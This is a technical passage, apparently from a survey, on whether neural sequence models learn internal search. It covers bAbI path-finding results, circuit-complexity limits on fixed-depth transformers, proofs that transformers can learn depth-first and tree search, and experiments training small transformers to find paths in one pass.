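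The networks described so far compute for a time that depends on the designer's settings or the length of the text. The Universal Transformer, which Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues introduced in 2018, can adjust how long it computes. An ordinary transformer has a stack of different layers, but this one applies the same layer repeatedly, so it can compute for longer without extra parameters. Such models are called recurrent-depth models. A learned mechanism called adaptive computation time produces a halting probability at each step and stops the computation when the running total is close to one. *MEMO* (Banino, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2020) lists the Universal Transformer's mean error on bAbI as 0.29 per cent, and a network trained on all twenty tasks together passed every one.

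MEMO builds on the end-to-end memory network with two main changes. The older network adds up the word vectors of a sentence before storing it, while MEMO keeps the parts of each fact separate and learns how to weight them, with several attention operations working in parallel. MEMO also learns when to stop, using a small recurrent network that receives, after each hop, the number of hops so far and the distance between the current and previous attention weights. If the weights have stopped changing, another hop would only retrieve the same information. Reinforcement learning trains this stopping rule with a reward of one for a correct answer, and an added term in the training objective penalizes the expected number of hops.

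PonderNet, by Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), makes halting easier to train. Let λₙ be the probability that the network stops at step *n* if it has not stopped before. The probability that it stops exactly there is then

*p*ₙ = λₙ(1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λₙ₋₁)

PonderNet produces an answer at every step. Training minimizes the errors of these answers, each weighted by *p*ₙ, the probability of stopping at step *n*, plus a penalty that grows as these probabilities deviate from a preset distribution. PonderNet also passed all twenty bAbI tasks.

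Learned halting comes closer to the 2015 proposal than anything else in this group. Nwadike and colleagues' definition of search requires a stopping condition and a number of steps that depends on the input. Here people built a loop with a stopping rule into the inference procedure, but they left training to determine what happens inside the loop. Unlike a programmed breadth-first search, a Universal Transformer has no built-in rule for which places to examine next or how to recognize the goal. The architecture allows a search of variable length but doesn't ensure that the model performs one.

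### The scores and how to read them

The table gives percentages of correct answers with 10,000 training examples per task. "Separate" means one network per task and "joint" means one network for all twenty. The pass mark is 95.

| Network | Training | Positional reasoning | Path finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory network with supporting facts | separate | 75.4 | 68.1 |
| End-to-end memory network, basic | separate | 59.7 | 33.4 |
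| Neural Reasoner, two layers | separate | 97.9 | 87.0 |
| Neural Reasoner, three layers | separate | 99.1 | 98.4 |
| End-to-end memory network, larger, with ReLU | separate | 81.4 | 97.7 |
| Differentiable neural computer | joint | 88.0 | 96.1 |
| Entity network | separate | 99.5 | 97.7 |
| Entity network | joint | 88.3 | 37.0 |
| Universal Transformer | joint | over 95 | over 95 |
| MEMO | joint | 100 | 100 |

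MEMO's appendix describes drawing training batches "from the test dataset". If taken literally, this would make MEMO's perfect bAbI scores meaningless, but it is probably a slip, since the same passage mentions separate training and test sets.

Most of these figures also come from the best of several runs. Researchers legitimately picked the run by its training or validation error, not its test score, but reporting only the best run hides how often training fails. Henaff and colleagues reproduce the averages for the differentiable neural computer over twenty random starting points. The mean error on path finding was 64.6 per cent, with a standard deviation of 37.4, against 3.9 per cent for the best run. With a spread that wide, some runs must have learned the task almost completely while others learned next to nothing. One good run is enough to show that a network can learn path finding,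 but the high average error is a better guide to whether it does so reliably.

These results fit badly with the idea that a search algorithm would solve both tasks. The larger end-to-end network and the differentiable neural computer pass path finding, which Weston and colleagues called a search problem, but fail positional reasoning. In the comparison by Henaff and colleagues, two related designs each pass the task that the other fails, so the two tasks probably present different obstacles. The neural Turing machine, a forerunner of the differentiable neural computer, had an error of 4.3 per cent on path finding and 25.5 per cent on positional reasoning. A variant called the dynamic neural Turing machine had errors of 39.5 and 1.2 per cent. The neural Turing machine did not pass path finding through a generally superior ability to reason, since it also got 31.5 per cent of the questions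 wrong on the easiest bAbI task, where a single sentence contains the answer.

### Two steps and twelve answers

The 2015 suggestion was wrong about these two tasks. Networks without a built-in search procedure passed them, and no one has shown that they needed to search internally to do so.

Graves and colleagues also point out that no bAbI route is longer than two steps. Most of the networks in the table do not produce those two steps in sequence. The end-to-end memory network and MEMO treat each pair of directions, such as "west, north", as a single label, and the Neural Reasoner also classifies. Path finding then becomes a choice among twelve labels. The differentiable neural computer outputs the directions as separate words, but it also needs only two.

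Memorization cannot fully explain the scores. *StepGame* reports that 19.8 per cent of the test questions do not appear in the training data with the same supporting sentences. Even if all the errors of the separately trained entity network fell on those questions, it would still have answered about 88 per cent of them correctly. The network had learned a rule for combining two directions, but that rule is the shared-room shortcut, which works only for two-step routes.

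The entity network's joint training result supports the same conclusion. When one network had to learn all twenty tasks, it got 63.0 per cent of the path-finding questions wrong in its best run and 70.4 per cent on average over five runs. Many of the other tasks also require combining facts about who is where, so training on them might have helped a network that had learned a general method for chaining facts. Instead, the entity network's path finding collapsed. Having to share the same twenty cells among twenty tasks could also have caused this, and the Universal Transformer and MEMO passed under joint training. The collapse is therefore weak evidence about networks in general, but it does show how fragile this network's solution was.

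Henaff and colleagues' other experiment shows that a model can handle long inputs without searching. They described two agents turning and moving on a ten-by-ten grid and asked where each one ended up. An entity network trained on up to 20 steps had an error of 1 per cent at 50 steps and 8 per cent at 80. The answer can depend on dozens of sentences, many more than in bAbI path finding. But the sentences come in the right order, and each one fully determines the next position, so there are no alternatives to examine.

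### Longer chains and larger graphs

Banino and colleagues suspected that repetitions between bAbI's training and test sets allowed degenerate solutions, and they borrowed a harder test from neuroscience. In paired associative inference, the memory contains pairs of images from sixteen hidden sequences. For a sequence A–B–C it holds the pairs A–B and B–C but never A–C. The network receives A and has to choose between C and a lure, which is the third image of another sequence in the same memory. Random choice between the two gives 50 per cent. Longer sequences require longer chains. These are the percentages of correct answers for the two ends of each sequence:

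| Ends of the sequence | End-to-end memory network | Differentiable neural computer | Universal Transformer | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to C | 61.0 | 96.9 | 85.6 | 98.3 |
| A to D | 48.6 | 58.6 | 44.2 | 97.2 |
| A to E | 48.3 | 48.8 | 47.9 | 84.5 |

Two of these three older designs had passed path finding at two steps under joint training, and the third had done so when trained on that task alone. With three links or more, all three scored at or near chance. They recalled the stored pairs well, with nearly all scores above 88 per cent. The task involves no real search, because the pairs form simple chains and a network that starts at A and never turns back cannot take a wrong turn. The networks failed at following a chain, which any search would also require.

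The second test does have wrong turns. It uses random graphs in which every vertex has links to its nearest neighbours, and the network has to name the vertices on a shortest path. The first of these is the hardest to get right, because it is furthest from the goal. Accuracy on it was:

| Graph and path | End-to-end memory network | Differentiable neural computer | Universal Transformer | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
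| 10 vertices, 2 links each, 2 steps | 95.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 vertices, 3 links each, 3 steps | 32.0 | 97.0 | 39.0 | 94.4 |
| 20 vertices, 5 links each, 3 steps | 24.0 | 30.0 | 28.0 | 69.2 |

All four networks succeed or nearly succeed on two-step routes, the length of every route in bAbI. When the route is one step longer and the graph is larger, the Universal Transformer's score drops from 100 per cent to 39. A network that picked at random among the links leaving the start would score 33 per cent in the second row and 20 per cent in the third. Most of the failing scores are only slightly higher. These networks had apparently learned to recognize a legal first move, but not to tell which one leads to the goal.

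The first two rows differ in the number of vertices and links as well as in path length, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of path length. The last two rows differ only in the number of links, which rises from three to five and increases the number of three-step walks from the start from 27 to 125. The differentiable neural computer's score falls from 97 per cent to 30. Search becomes harder as the number of alternatives grows, so one would expect this drop if the network could examine only a few routes.

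MEMO does better, though it still gets almost a third of the first vertices wrong in the densest graphs. Its designers also ran the competing networks, and methods often do worse when run by people who did not develop them. However, MEMO's designers helped the end-to-end network with the second vertex by giving it the correct first one. Without that help, its accuracy on the second vertex of the densest graphs fell from 43.0 to 22.3 per cent.

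### Training a network on harder and harder graphs

Graves and colleagues had already tried to teach the differentiable neural computer to find longer paths, using a more elaborate training method. They gave it random graphs as lists of triples, each containing a start vertex, an end vertex and an edge label. One task, traversal, was to follow a given series of edge labels and report the vertices along the way. Another was to find a shortest path of up to five steps.

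They trained it with a curriculum of lessons in which the graphs and paths gradually grew, and reported that this was essential for every experiment except bAbI. On traversal, their network reached 98.8 per cent in the final lesson after about a million examples. The best LSTM they could find never completed the first lesson, averaging 37 per cent after almost two million. Banino and colleagues apparently did not use such a curriculum, so the 30 per cent in their densest graphs may reflect the training as much as the network.

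The network received further help with shortest paths. After the query, it had ten time steps with no input in which to compute before answering. During training, an optimal planner worked out the best next step from wherever the network was, even if it had got there by mistake. While the network gave its answer, the program let it choose only edges that left the current vertex.

The planner is a search algorithm, but it supplied only training targets and was not used at test time. The restriction to existing edges still applied at test time, but it only prevents impossible moves and does not compare routes. Any search therefore had to take place in the controller and its memory, mostly during the ten silent steps, which makes it internal search.

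There is some evidence that the network learned to search. Graves and colleagues visualized a trained network's memory use and report that it seemed to explore the links leading out from both the start and the goal until the two explorations met. This procedure is called bidirectional search, and nobody had programmed it into the network. However, the visualization shows which stored edges the network read, not how it used them.

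They then tested the networks, without retraining, on a map of the London Underground. When the question named the lines to take, accuracy over seven steps was 98.8 per cent. When the network had to find a shortest route, it succeeded on 55.3 per cent of the four-step routes. Both tasks require reading the same map and chaining edges together, but the second also requires choosing between edges, which makes it much harder even though its routes are shorter. Still, no two-step shortcut could come close to 55.3 per cent on four-step routes through an unfamiliar map.

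A last experiment removed the planner's guidance. In a puzzle with up to six numbered blocks on a three-by-three board, the network first received several goals, each a list of constraints such as "block 6 below block 2", and only later heard which one to carry out. It was trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for satisfying the constraints and again with a curriculum. Graves and colleagues used a simple classifier to read the first move for the chosen goal from the memory just after the network had stored that goal, often many steps before it could act. The classifier was correct 89 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for a guess based on how common each move was. The network had therefore settled on a first move in advance. It could have done so by comparing several possible sequences of moves, or by learning which first move tends to suit a given board and goal, and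 the classifier's accuracy does not show which.

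## Proofs about what sequence models can represent and learn

Most of the networks that Banino and colleagues tested found two-step routes but failed on three-step routes in denser graphs. Training may have failed to find weights that solve the harder problems, or no such weights may exist for those networks. For transformers, theorists have worked out much of what a network can compute before it answers, and more recently they have begun to prove which of those computations it can learn through training.

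### Why depth limits a single pass

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can run out of layers during a calculation in which each step depends on the previous step's result. Making the network wider, with longer vectors or more attention heads, lets each layer do more at once but doesn't add consecutive steps.

In circuit theory, a circuit consists of simple gates wired together, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a certain number of its inputs are 1. Like attention, it can combine any number of inputs in one step. TC⁰ is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of threshold gates whose depth stays fixed as the input grows and whose number of gates grows at most polynomially with input length. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that TC⁰ circuits can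 compute anything a fixed-depth transformer computes in one pass, even if the transformer's width grows polynomially with input length. Proofs of this kind usually assume limited precision, about log *n* bits per number for an input of *n* tokens.

TC⁰ circuits can multiply long numbers and sort lists, so they are not weak. But they apparently cannot solve reachability, which is the problem of deciding whether a graph contains a route from one given vertex to another. The evidence comes from a series of classes, each of which contains the one before:

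TC⁰ ⊆ NC¹ ⊆ L ⊆ NL

NC¹ contains the problems that circuits with two-input gates can solve in logarithmic depth. L contains the problems that a computer can solve with a logarithmic amount of working memory, which is enough to store a few positions in a graph but not a list of every vertex visited. NL is the same, except that the computer may guess, and it succeeds if any series of guesses leads to a solution. Such a computer can solve reachability by guessing a route one vertex at a time. In directed graphs, reachability is among the hardest problems in NL, so if TC⁰ circuits could solve it, they could solve everything in NL. In undirected graphs, it is among the hardest problems in L.

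Even a chain without branches seems too hard to follow in one pass. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which the input lists the edges of two separate chains in any order, and the model has to name the last vertex of the chain that contains a given start. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer of fixed depth can do this in one pass for chains of every length. The proof starts from the problem of composing shuffles of five objects, which is among the hardest in NC¹. Following one object through a series of shuffles amounts to following a chain of positions. The theorem guarantees only that accuracy falls short of 100 per cent by some fixed amount at some chain length, so it does not predict how badly a particular network will do.

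### The assumptions and whether they still stand

These limits depend on assumptions:

| Limit | Assumption |
|---|---|
| One pass of fixed depth cannot solve reachability in directed graphs | TC⁰ ≠ NL |
| The same for undirected graphs | TC⁰ ≠ L |
| The same for following one of two chains to its end | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| In narrow transformers, the depth needed for connectivity grows at least logarithmically | One-versus-two-cycle conjecture |

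TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ is the strongest of the three assumptions about TC⁰, because it implies the other two. The cycle conjecture comes from the study of many computers working in parallel, each with room for only a small part of the input. Suppose a graph of *N* vertices is either one ring or two rings of half the size. The area around any vertex looks the same in both cases. According to the conjecture, the number of communication rounds the computers need to tell the two cases apart grows with log *N*.

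All four assumptions apparently remained unproved in late November 2026, although AI systems had settled many old problems that autumn. Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026) describes OpenAI's October release of 722 manuscripts, one of which proves that L = RL = BPL. This means that random numbers do not let a computer with logarithmic memory solve more problems. The proof does not settle whether guessing does, which is the question of L and NL. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the release, lists forty groups of results in theoretical computer science, and none of their titles announces a proof or disproof of an assumption in the table. In November, Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Computational Complexity's blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) calls it the most important complexity result of the year so far, but adds that it offers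 no technique for separating the traditional classes, which include all of those above.

Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports OpenAI's proof that the exponential-time hypothesis is false. Since 1999, researchers had based many hardness results on this standard assumption about the satisfiability problem 3-SAT. The refutation has no direct bearing on TC⁰, but it is a reason to keep stating the theorems as conditional. If TC⁰ turned out to equal NL, the argument that fixed-depth transformers cannot solve reachability would fail.

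### Doubling the distance with each round

A network whose depth grows with the graph escapes the limit, and the depth does not need to grow much. Take a path of eight edges:

```
0 → 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5 → 6 → 7 → 8
```

A walker needs eight steps to get from 0 to 8. A transformer can establish that the route exists in three rounds by joining segments it already has:

| Round | Longest segments | How the segment from 0 arises |
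|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 edge | the input contains 0 → 1 |
| 1 | 2 edges | 0 → 1 joins 1 → 2 |
| 2 | 4 edges | 0 → 2 joins 2 → 4 |
| 3 | 8 edges | 0 → 4 joins 4 → 8 |

The last join works only because the network has also built the segment from 4 to 8, far from the start. In every round it extends the segments from all vertices at once. Let *B*ₗ(*i*, *j*) be true if a route of at most 2ˡ edges leads from *i* to *j*. Then *B*₀ comes directly from the list of edges (each vertex also counts as reaching itself), and

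*B*ₗ₊₁(*i*, *j*) is true if, for some vertex *k*, both *B*ₗ(*i*, *k*) and *B*ₗ(*k*, *j*) are true.

Dead ends in the graph would not add rounds, because the network would fill in the routes along them at the same time as the others. This is internal search, but the network has no current position and so never backtracks. It requires a lot of parallel work. With nine vertices, each round involves 81 pairs and 729 triples. An end-to-end memory network cannot double its reach in this way, because its stored sentences never interact and each hop extends only the chains that begin at the question.

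Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer that carries out the recursion, using 17 layers for preparation, two for each round and one to read off the answer. A graph with *n* vertices needs ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ rounds, so the total is 18 + 2⌈log₂ *n*⌉ layers. The 32 layers found in some small language models are enough for graphs of up to 128 vertices, and 80 layers are enough for up to 2.1 billion.

These figures are less impressive given the workspace the construction needs. The input is a complete table showing which vertices have edges between them, followed by *n*³ blank tokens, one for each triple of vertices, where the network does the joining. That is about 2.1 million blank tokens for 128 vertices, and about 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion vertices. The construction also decides only whether a route exists. To choose a first step, a network would also have to check which neighbours of the start can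 reach the goal.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, reach logarithmic depth more efficiently by proving that a transformer can imitate the system of parallel computers described above with about one layer per communication round. Known algorithms for that system therefore carry over to transformers. For example, a transformer can find the connected parts of an undirected graph with depth that grows with log *D*, where *D* is the largest distance within any part, and width that grows only as a small power of the input's length. The parallel system can also imitate a transformer, so if the cycle conjecture holds, a narrow transformer cannot solve this task with depth much smaller than log *D*. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024) extends this lower bound to a class of tasks equivalent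 to connectivity.

Training can find solutions of about this depth, at least for following a chain. Sanford and colleagues used a task in which the model repeatedly looks up the letter that followed the previous occurrence of the current letter. In "baebcabebdea", the *a* before the final *a* is followed by *b*, and the *b* before that one is followed by *c*, so the answer after two hops is *c*. Their construction for *k* hops has ⌊log₂ *k*⌋ + 2 layers. Trained transformers with four, five and six layers did well up to 4, 8 and 16 hops respectively, which matches the formula, and their attention patterns resembled the construction.

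Merrill and Sabharwal found a similar match when transformers were trained to compose shuffles of five objects. The depth the transformers needed grew in proportion to the logarithm of the sequence length, while width would have had to grow exponentially to have the same effect. Merrill and Sabharwal did not train networks on reachability, and neither task involves choosing between alternatives.

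Logarithmic depth is probably not enough for every kind of deduction. In reachability, each inference has one premise (if you can reach the office, you can reach the garden). Deduction using rules with several premises, such as "if A and B, then C", can be among the hardest problems in P, the class of problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that transformers of logarithmic depth cannot solve these problems unless all of P has fast parallel algorithms, which theorists doubt. This limit matters for the 2015 claim, which Weston and colleagues extended to more advanced induction and deduction.

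### What written steps add

Each token a model writes before its answer adds a forward pass. A four-layer transformer that writes 100 tokens can therefore perform a calculation up to about 400 layers long, although each pass gives the next only one token.

That is enough to run a step-by-step algorithm, because the text can serve as the algorithm's memory. In breadth-first search, the model writes down each vertex it visits. To continue, a pass must find the next vertex whose neighbours it has not yet listed, look up an edge that leaves it, and check that the neighbour is new. A fixed number of layers can handle one such step, however many steps the search takes. The model can simulate a Turing machine similarly, by writing down each change to the tape and using attention to find the latest entry for the cell the machine is reading. Earlier proofs that Sanford and colleagues cite show that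 chain of thought can do this with a number of tokens that grows polynomially with the machine's running time.

A few written steps are not enough to follow a long chain. Ran-Milo and colleagues extend their limit on chain following to any constant number of written steps, and Merrill and Sabharwal show that a fixed-depth transformer that writes on the order of log *n* tokens can still solve only problems in TC⁰. The doubling argument needed only log *n* rounds because each round updates a whole table, whereas a written token records only one item. On the eight-edge path, doubling takes three rounds and writing out the route takes eight tokens. Sanford and colleagues prove, without relying on any conjecture, that a one-layer transformer needs at least *k* written tokens to follow *k* hops, unless the layer is very wide.

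Weston and colleagues were partly right. If the standard assumptions hold, a transformer of fixed depth that answers immediately cannot find paths in graphs of every size. But a transformer can represent a solution without a built-in search if its depth grows with the graph or if it can write enough intermediate steps before answering.

### How many layers depth-first search needs

The general proofs show that networks can represent written search, but not how small those networks can be. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, answer this question for depth-first search in directed graphs. The prompt lists the edges, the goal and the start. The model then writes out the search vertex by vertex, including each return from a dead end. A vertex's children are the vertices its outgoing edges lead to.

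Size here means the number of attention heads times the vector length times the number of bits per number, which is roughly how much information one layer can deliver to one token. On dense graphs with *N* vertices, a single layer needs a size of order *N*² even to find the only edge that leaves a given vertex and name its target.

Following an edge is hard with one layer because each edge occupies several tokens, such as "garden" and "bathroom" for an edge from garden to bathroom. When the current vertex is the garden, attention can find the earlier token "garden", but that token does not yet contain any information about the bathroom, and nothing in the token "bathroom" marks it as the garden's child.

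The proof turns this into a problem about sending messages. Alice has a list of *M* bits, and Bob wants to know one of them. If Alice can't find out which one, she has to send on the order of *M* bits. Ma and Sojoudi arrange her bits in a grid and turn each into an edge from a vertex for its row to one of two vertices for its column, one meaning 0 and the other 1. Bob selects a bit by changing the start of its edge to the vertex in the question. If the network outputs the correct target, Bob learns his bit. Alice's tokens can affect the answer only through the single layer's attention heads, so those heads must be able to carry about *M* bits. A graph of *N* vertices has room for roughly *N*²/9 bits.

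With two layers, a size of order *N* log *N* is enough for the entire depth-first search. The first layer copies each token's predecessor into it, so "bathroom" contains the whole edge from garden to bathroom, and each vertex in the written trace contains the move that led to it. The second layer has two heads. The forward head adds a score *c*₁ to every child of the current vertex and subtracts *c*₁ from a vertex each time it appears in the trace. The backtracking head adds a smaller score *c*₂ to a vertex for each arrival from it and subtracts *c*₂ for each departure to it. The network sets negative totals from either head to zero, then adds the two heads' totals for each vertex.

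Suppose edges lead from the office to the garden, and from the garden to the bedroom and the bathroom. The model is looking for the bathroom and has written "office, garden, bedroom, garden". Leaving aside small errors in the copying, the scores for its next step are:

| Room | Forward head | Backtracking head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom | *c*₁ | 0 | *c*₁ |
| Bedroom | *c*₁ − *c*₁ = 0 | *c*₂ − *c*₂ = 0 | 0 |
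| Office | −*c*₁, set to 0 | *c*₂ | *c*₂ |

Since *c*₁ is larger than *c*₂, the model goes to the bathroom. If the bathroom had been another dead end, its score would now be zero too, and the model would return to the office. The network uses the text to determine which rooms have been visited and how to go back, and nothing outside the network keeps track of either.

For 1,000 vertices, *N*² is a million and *N* log₂ *N* is about 10,000, though the theorems leave out constant factors. This gap is only in the amount of information one layer has to deliver. The number of parameters grows as *N*² in both cases, and a dense graph takes up about *N*² tokens of the prompt anyway. Larger graphs also need longer vectors, so the construction gives a separate network for each maximum number of vertices. The second layer uses linear attention instead of the softmax attention used in most language models.

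Further layers let the network look ahead internally before each written step. With *k* layers, where *k* is at least 3, it can detect whether the goal lies within

*L* = 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³

steps of the current vertex:

| Layers | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps ahead | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 33 | 129 |

The doubling argument applies again here. The first three layers cover the setup, the immediate neighbours and the final choice, and each additional layer doubles the radius the network has computed around each vertex. Six layers are therefore enough to detect the goal from the start of the eight-edge path. If an unvisited child leads to the goal within that radius, the model moves to that child. Otherwise, it uses ordinary depth-first search.

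The resulting procedure combines internal and written search. It does not guarantee a short route, because the network only tests whether a child is close enough to the goal. When two children pass, it takes the first in a fixed order, even if the other is closer. Ma and Sojoudi note that an exponentially longer horizon does not by itself make the search exponentially faster in the worst case. The construction assumes that tokens can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, which they cannot do in a standard text-generating model.

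### Learning depth-first search from examples

In the results so far, theorists chose the weights. Ma and Sojoudi also prove that training can find suitable weights for the two-layer network if the examples show each step of a depth-first search. Their proof uses gradient flow, an idealization of training in which the weights change continuously to reduce the average error over all possible examples, rather than in discrete steps based on samples.

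The training data contain only one graph, with its vertices randomly renamed in each example. A path of three edges leads to a hub, which has edges to *K* dead ends. In the part of the trace used for training, the model enters the hub, visits each dead end, returning to the hub after each one, and then leaves the way it came. By the theorem, training on these traces is enough for the model to learn depth-first search on every directed graph with the same number of vertices. The error on the worst such graph shrinks almost in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is training time.

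Training on one graph can teach a rule for all graphs, including graphs with cycles, because of the renaming and because the starting weights treat all vertices alike. Under these conditions, each of the four matrices being trained keeps only two distinct values, one for when two vertices are the same and one for when they are different. Training therefore adjusts only eight numbers, none of which can store a fact about a particular vertex. During training, the forward head's strength grows twice as fast as the backtracking head's, so the model comes to rank moving to an unvisited child above backtracking.

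Ma and Sojoudi tested the prediction numerically on 300 random graphs of 16 vertices. From about *t* = 40, the model chose the right next step in most of the 64,325 search states. The states it got right last, at about *t* = 20,000, were those in which the current vertex also had an edge back to the vertex the search had come from. Both heads then favour the way back, which makes it harder for the model to choose a new child.

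Before training begins, the theorists set the network's entire first layer and fix what each head in the second layer adds and subtracts, so training only determines which tokens the second-layer heads attend to. If every weight starts at the same value, the backtracking head never becomes active under one common convention for calculating gradients. The training traces demonstrate search, including backtracking, so the result is about learning to imitate a search rather than discovering one.

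### Learning from the final answer alone

In reinforcement learning, the model tries its own steps and receives a reward that depends on the outcome. Ran-Milo and colleagues study this for their two-chain task. A one-layer transformer writes vertices until it reaches the end of either chain, and it receives a reward of one if that is the chain it started on. It isn't shown the intermediate vertices or graded on them.

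This reward does not require an efficient method, because a model that wanders back and forth along the correct chain and almost never crosses to the other one will also reach the right end eventually. If enough training examples start near the end of a chain, training still leads to direct traversal, in which every step follows an edge forward. The training time needed grows with the square of the chain length *n*. Afterwards, the model can follow chains from any starting vertex, including ones much farther from the end than those in the easy examples.

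If training includes no easy examples, meaning that every example starts at least some fixed fraction of the chain away from the chain's end, the model's behaviour stays close to its initial behaviour for a time that grows exponentially with *n*.

Short chains give a clearer training signal than long ones. Before training, the model sometimes jumps to an unrelated vertex, after which it is equally likely to finish at either end, so the reward contains no information about whether the earlier steps were good. If each step had a 10 per cent chance of a jump, the model would complete five steps without one 59 per cent of the time, but 50 steps only 0.5 per cent of the time. Nearly all the rewards on long chains would then be effectively random. The rule the model learns from short chains works just as well on long ones.

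The one-layer network here is consistent with the *N*² bound of Ma and Sojoudi. Ran-Milo and colleagues represent each edge as a single token, so no layer has to connect a source to its target. But the vocabulary then has *N*² possible edge tokens, each with its own coordinate in the network's vectors.

Their proof assumes linear attention, gradient flow and a symmetric starting point, and it trains only the attention matrix. The model is not allowed to output edges or repeat the vertex it has just written. It must also begin with a slight preference for going forward, which stands in for pretraining. The positive theorem also requires every example to be either quite easy or quite hard, probably because of the method of proof. The same pattern appeared in small experiments without most of these simplifications, and when they trained the language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of arithmetic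 equations. On problems of the highest difficulty, 15, the model reached 52.9 per cent accuracy after training only on such problems and 96.2 per cent after training on a mixture of difficulties from 1 to 15. A mixture that stopped at 10 still gave 91.6 per cent.

The chains never branch, so going forward is always right. The theorem is about learning to take written steps and not about search.

### Learning to search a hidden tree

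*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies a search problem with branches and dead ends. An agent has to find a goal hidden at one of the leaves of a tree, where each inner vertex has *k* children and the leaves have none. The agent does not receive the tree as input. At each step it observes only the name of its current vertex and whether that vertex is an inner vertex, a wrong leaf or the goal, and then it moves up or to one of the children. It is rewarded only for reaching the goal.

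Two attention heads suffice here as well. One retrieves the moves the agent has already made from the current vertex and lowers their scores. The other reads the status of the vertex and raises the score of "up" at a wrong leaf and lowers it elsewhere. Once the agent has tried every child of an inner vertex, the moves to those children score so low that "up" scores highest, even though the second head lowers its score. The agent therefore performs depth-first search, choosing at random among untried children.

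Training starts with all the trainable matrices set to zero and has two stages. The first uses trees of depth one, where all the leaves are children of the root. The agent learns to return from a wrong leaf and try a different one, but it does not learn to leave an inner vertex whose children it has exhausted, because in these trees it always finds the goal first. On a tree of depth *l*, it can therefore search the last group of siblings thoroughly, but it has to guess correctly at each of the *l* − 1 branchings above them. If each inner vertex has *k* children, its success rate is at most of order 1/*k*ˡ⁻¹. With three children per vertex and a depth of four, the chance of guessing correctly at every branching is 1 in 27.

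In the second stage, the agent trains on trees of depth two and learns the missing behaviour without being shown how to backtrack. Yang and colleagues prove that it then succeeds with a probability as close to one as desired on trees of any depth up to a chosen maximum. When some branches are more likely than others to contain the goal and the reward loses value over time, the ideal policy is to try the most likely child first. In their experiments, training approached this policy, but the training theorem covers only equally likely branches.

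This result comes closest to learning a search from scratch, but the setup again removes much of the difficulty. The designers choose which parts of the history each head can compare, and training sets only the strengths of those comparisons. In the second stage, they freeze everything except the part that responds to earlier moves. The environment also ends the episode whenever the agent repeats a move from the same vertex or tries an impossible one, which strongly discourages going in circles. Because the graph is a tree, the agent cannot reach the same vertex by two different routes.

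### From the theorems to real training

The simplifications make the proofs tractable, and some experiments suggest that they are not essential. But a theorem about eight numbers or a single attention matrix cannot show that a large transformer will learn the same mechanism when all its weights change at once.

The largest gap between these proofs and real training may be the absence of shortcuts such as memorization. In the work on directed graphs, random renaming and symmetrical starting weights prevent the network from memorizing facts about individual vertices. Real training data contain many such facts, and bAbI's training set even contained most of the test questions. A proof that excludes memorization does not show whether training would produce a search procedure when memorization also reduces the error.

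The negative results do not automatically transfer to language models either. The exponential delay in Ran-Milo and colleagues depends on a starting model that often jumps between chains. A language model that already follows edges reliably would get informative rewards on much longer chains, so it might learn from hard examples alone. The growth rates in the theorems also omit constants, which can determine whether training is practical.

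All three training theorems concern models that take one step at a time. Learning to search within a single pass is a separate problem, and Sanford and colleagues left open how training finds parallel solutions. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) addresses this question for connectivity without chain of thought, and its proof of success also depends on the right training data.

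## Training transformers to find a path in one pass

In practice, a trained network can learn the shortcuts that the theorems excluded. Several groups have trained small transformers from scratch to output the next step towards a goal without writing any intermediate steps, so any search must happen inside the network.

Saparov and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next vertex on a route from a start to a goal, given a shuffled list of the graph's edges. The graphs are directed and acyclic, so no route leads back to where it began. A program generated new problems throughout training, and the researchers removed any that also appeared in the test set, so the results cannot be explained by repeated test questions, which may have inflated the scores on bAbI.

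### Measuring look-ahead

The same task can take the form of a logic puzzle. In one example, Alice is a mammal, and the puzzle asks for the first step in proving that she can shiver. The rules form this graph:

```
mammal → has fur → sheds
mammal → warm-blooded → can shiver
bird   → warm-blooded
```

In symbols, the look-ahead is

*L* = min(|*P*|, maxᵢ |*S*ᵢ|)

where |*P*| is the length of the correct route in edges and the |*S*ᵢ| are the lengths of the wrong branches. The route to "can shiver" has two edges and so does the wrong branch to "sheds", so the look-ahead is 2. After one step, a search has reached "has fur" and "warm-blooded". Neither is the goal and both lead further, so only the second step shows which was right.

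The look-ahead measure does not depend on the number of wrong branches. A start vertex with twenty long branches has the same look-ahead as one with two, although the number of links per vertex made a large difference to the networks Banino and colleagues tested.

### Three kinds of training graph

Saparov and colleagues compared three ways of generating graphs. The simplest method places the vertices in a row, draws edges to each one from one to four earlier vertices, and then renames all the vertices at random. These random graphs rarely require much search because their look-ahead is usually one or two. In graphs with 41 vertices, it almost never exceeds six.

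In a star graph, the start is at the centre, several chains of equal length lead away from it, and the goal is at the end of one chain. The number and length of the chains vary between graphs.

The researchers designed balanced graphs so that every look-ahead appears equally often. Their program lays out a route of *L* edges and adds wrong branches that are at least as long, so that a network cannot rule one out early. With only these edges, the start would always be the only vertex with no incoming edge, and every other vertex would have exactly one. A network could exploit these patterns, so the program also adds a chain leading into the start and some extra vertices with random links. In a graph of 41 vertices, the look-ahead can be at most 20, because the start and two branches of 20 edges use all the vertices.

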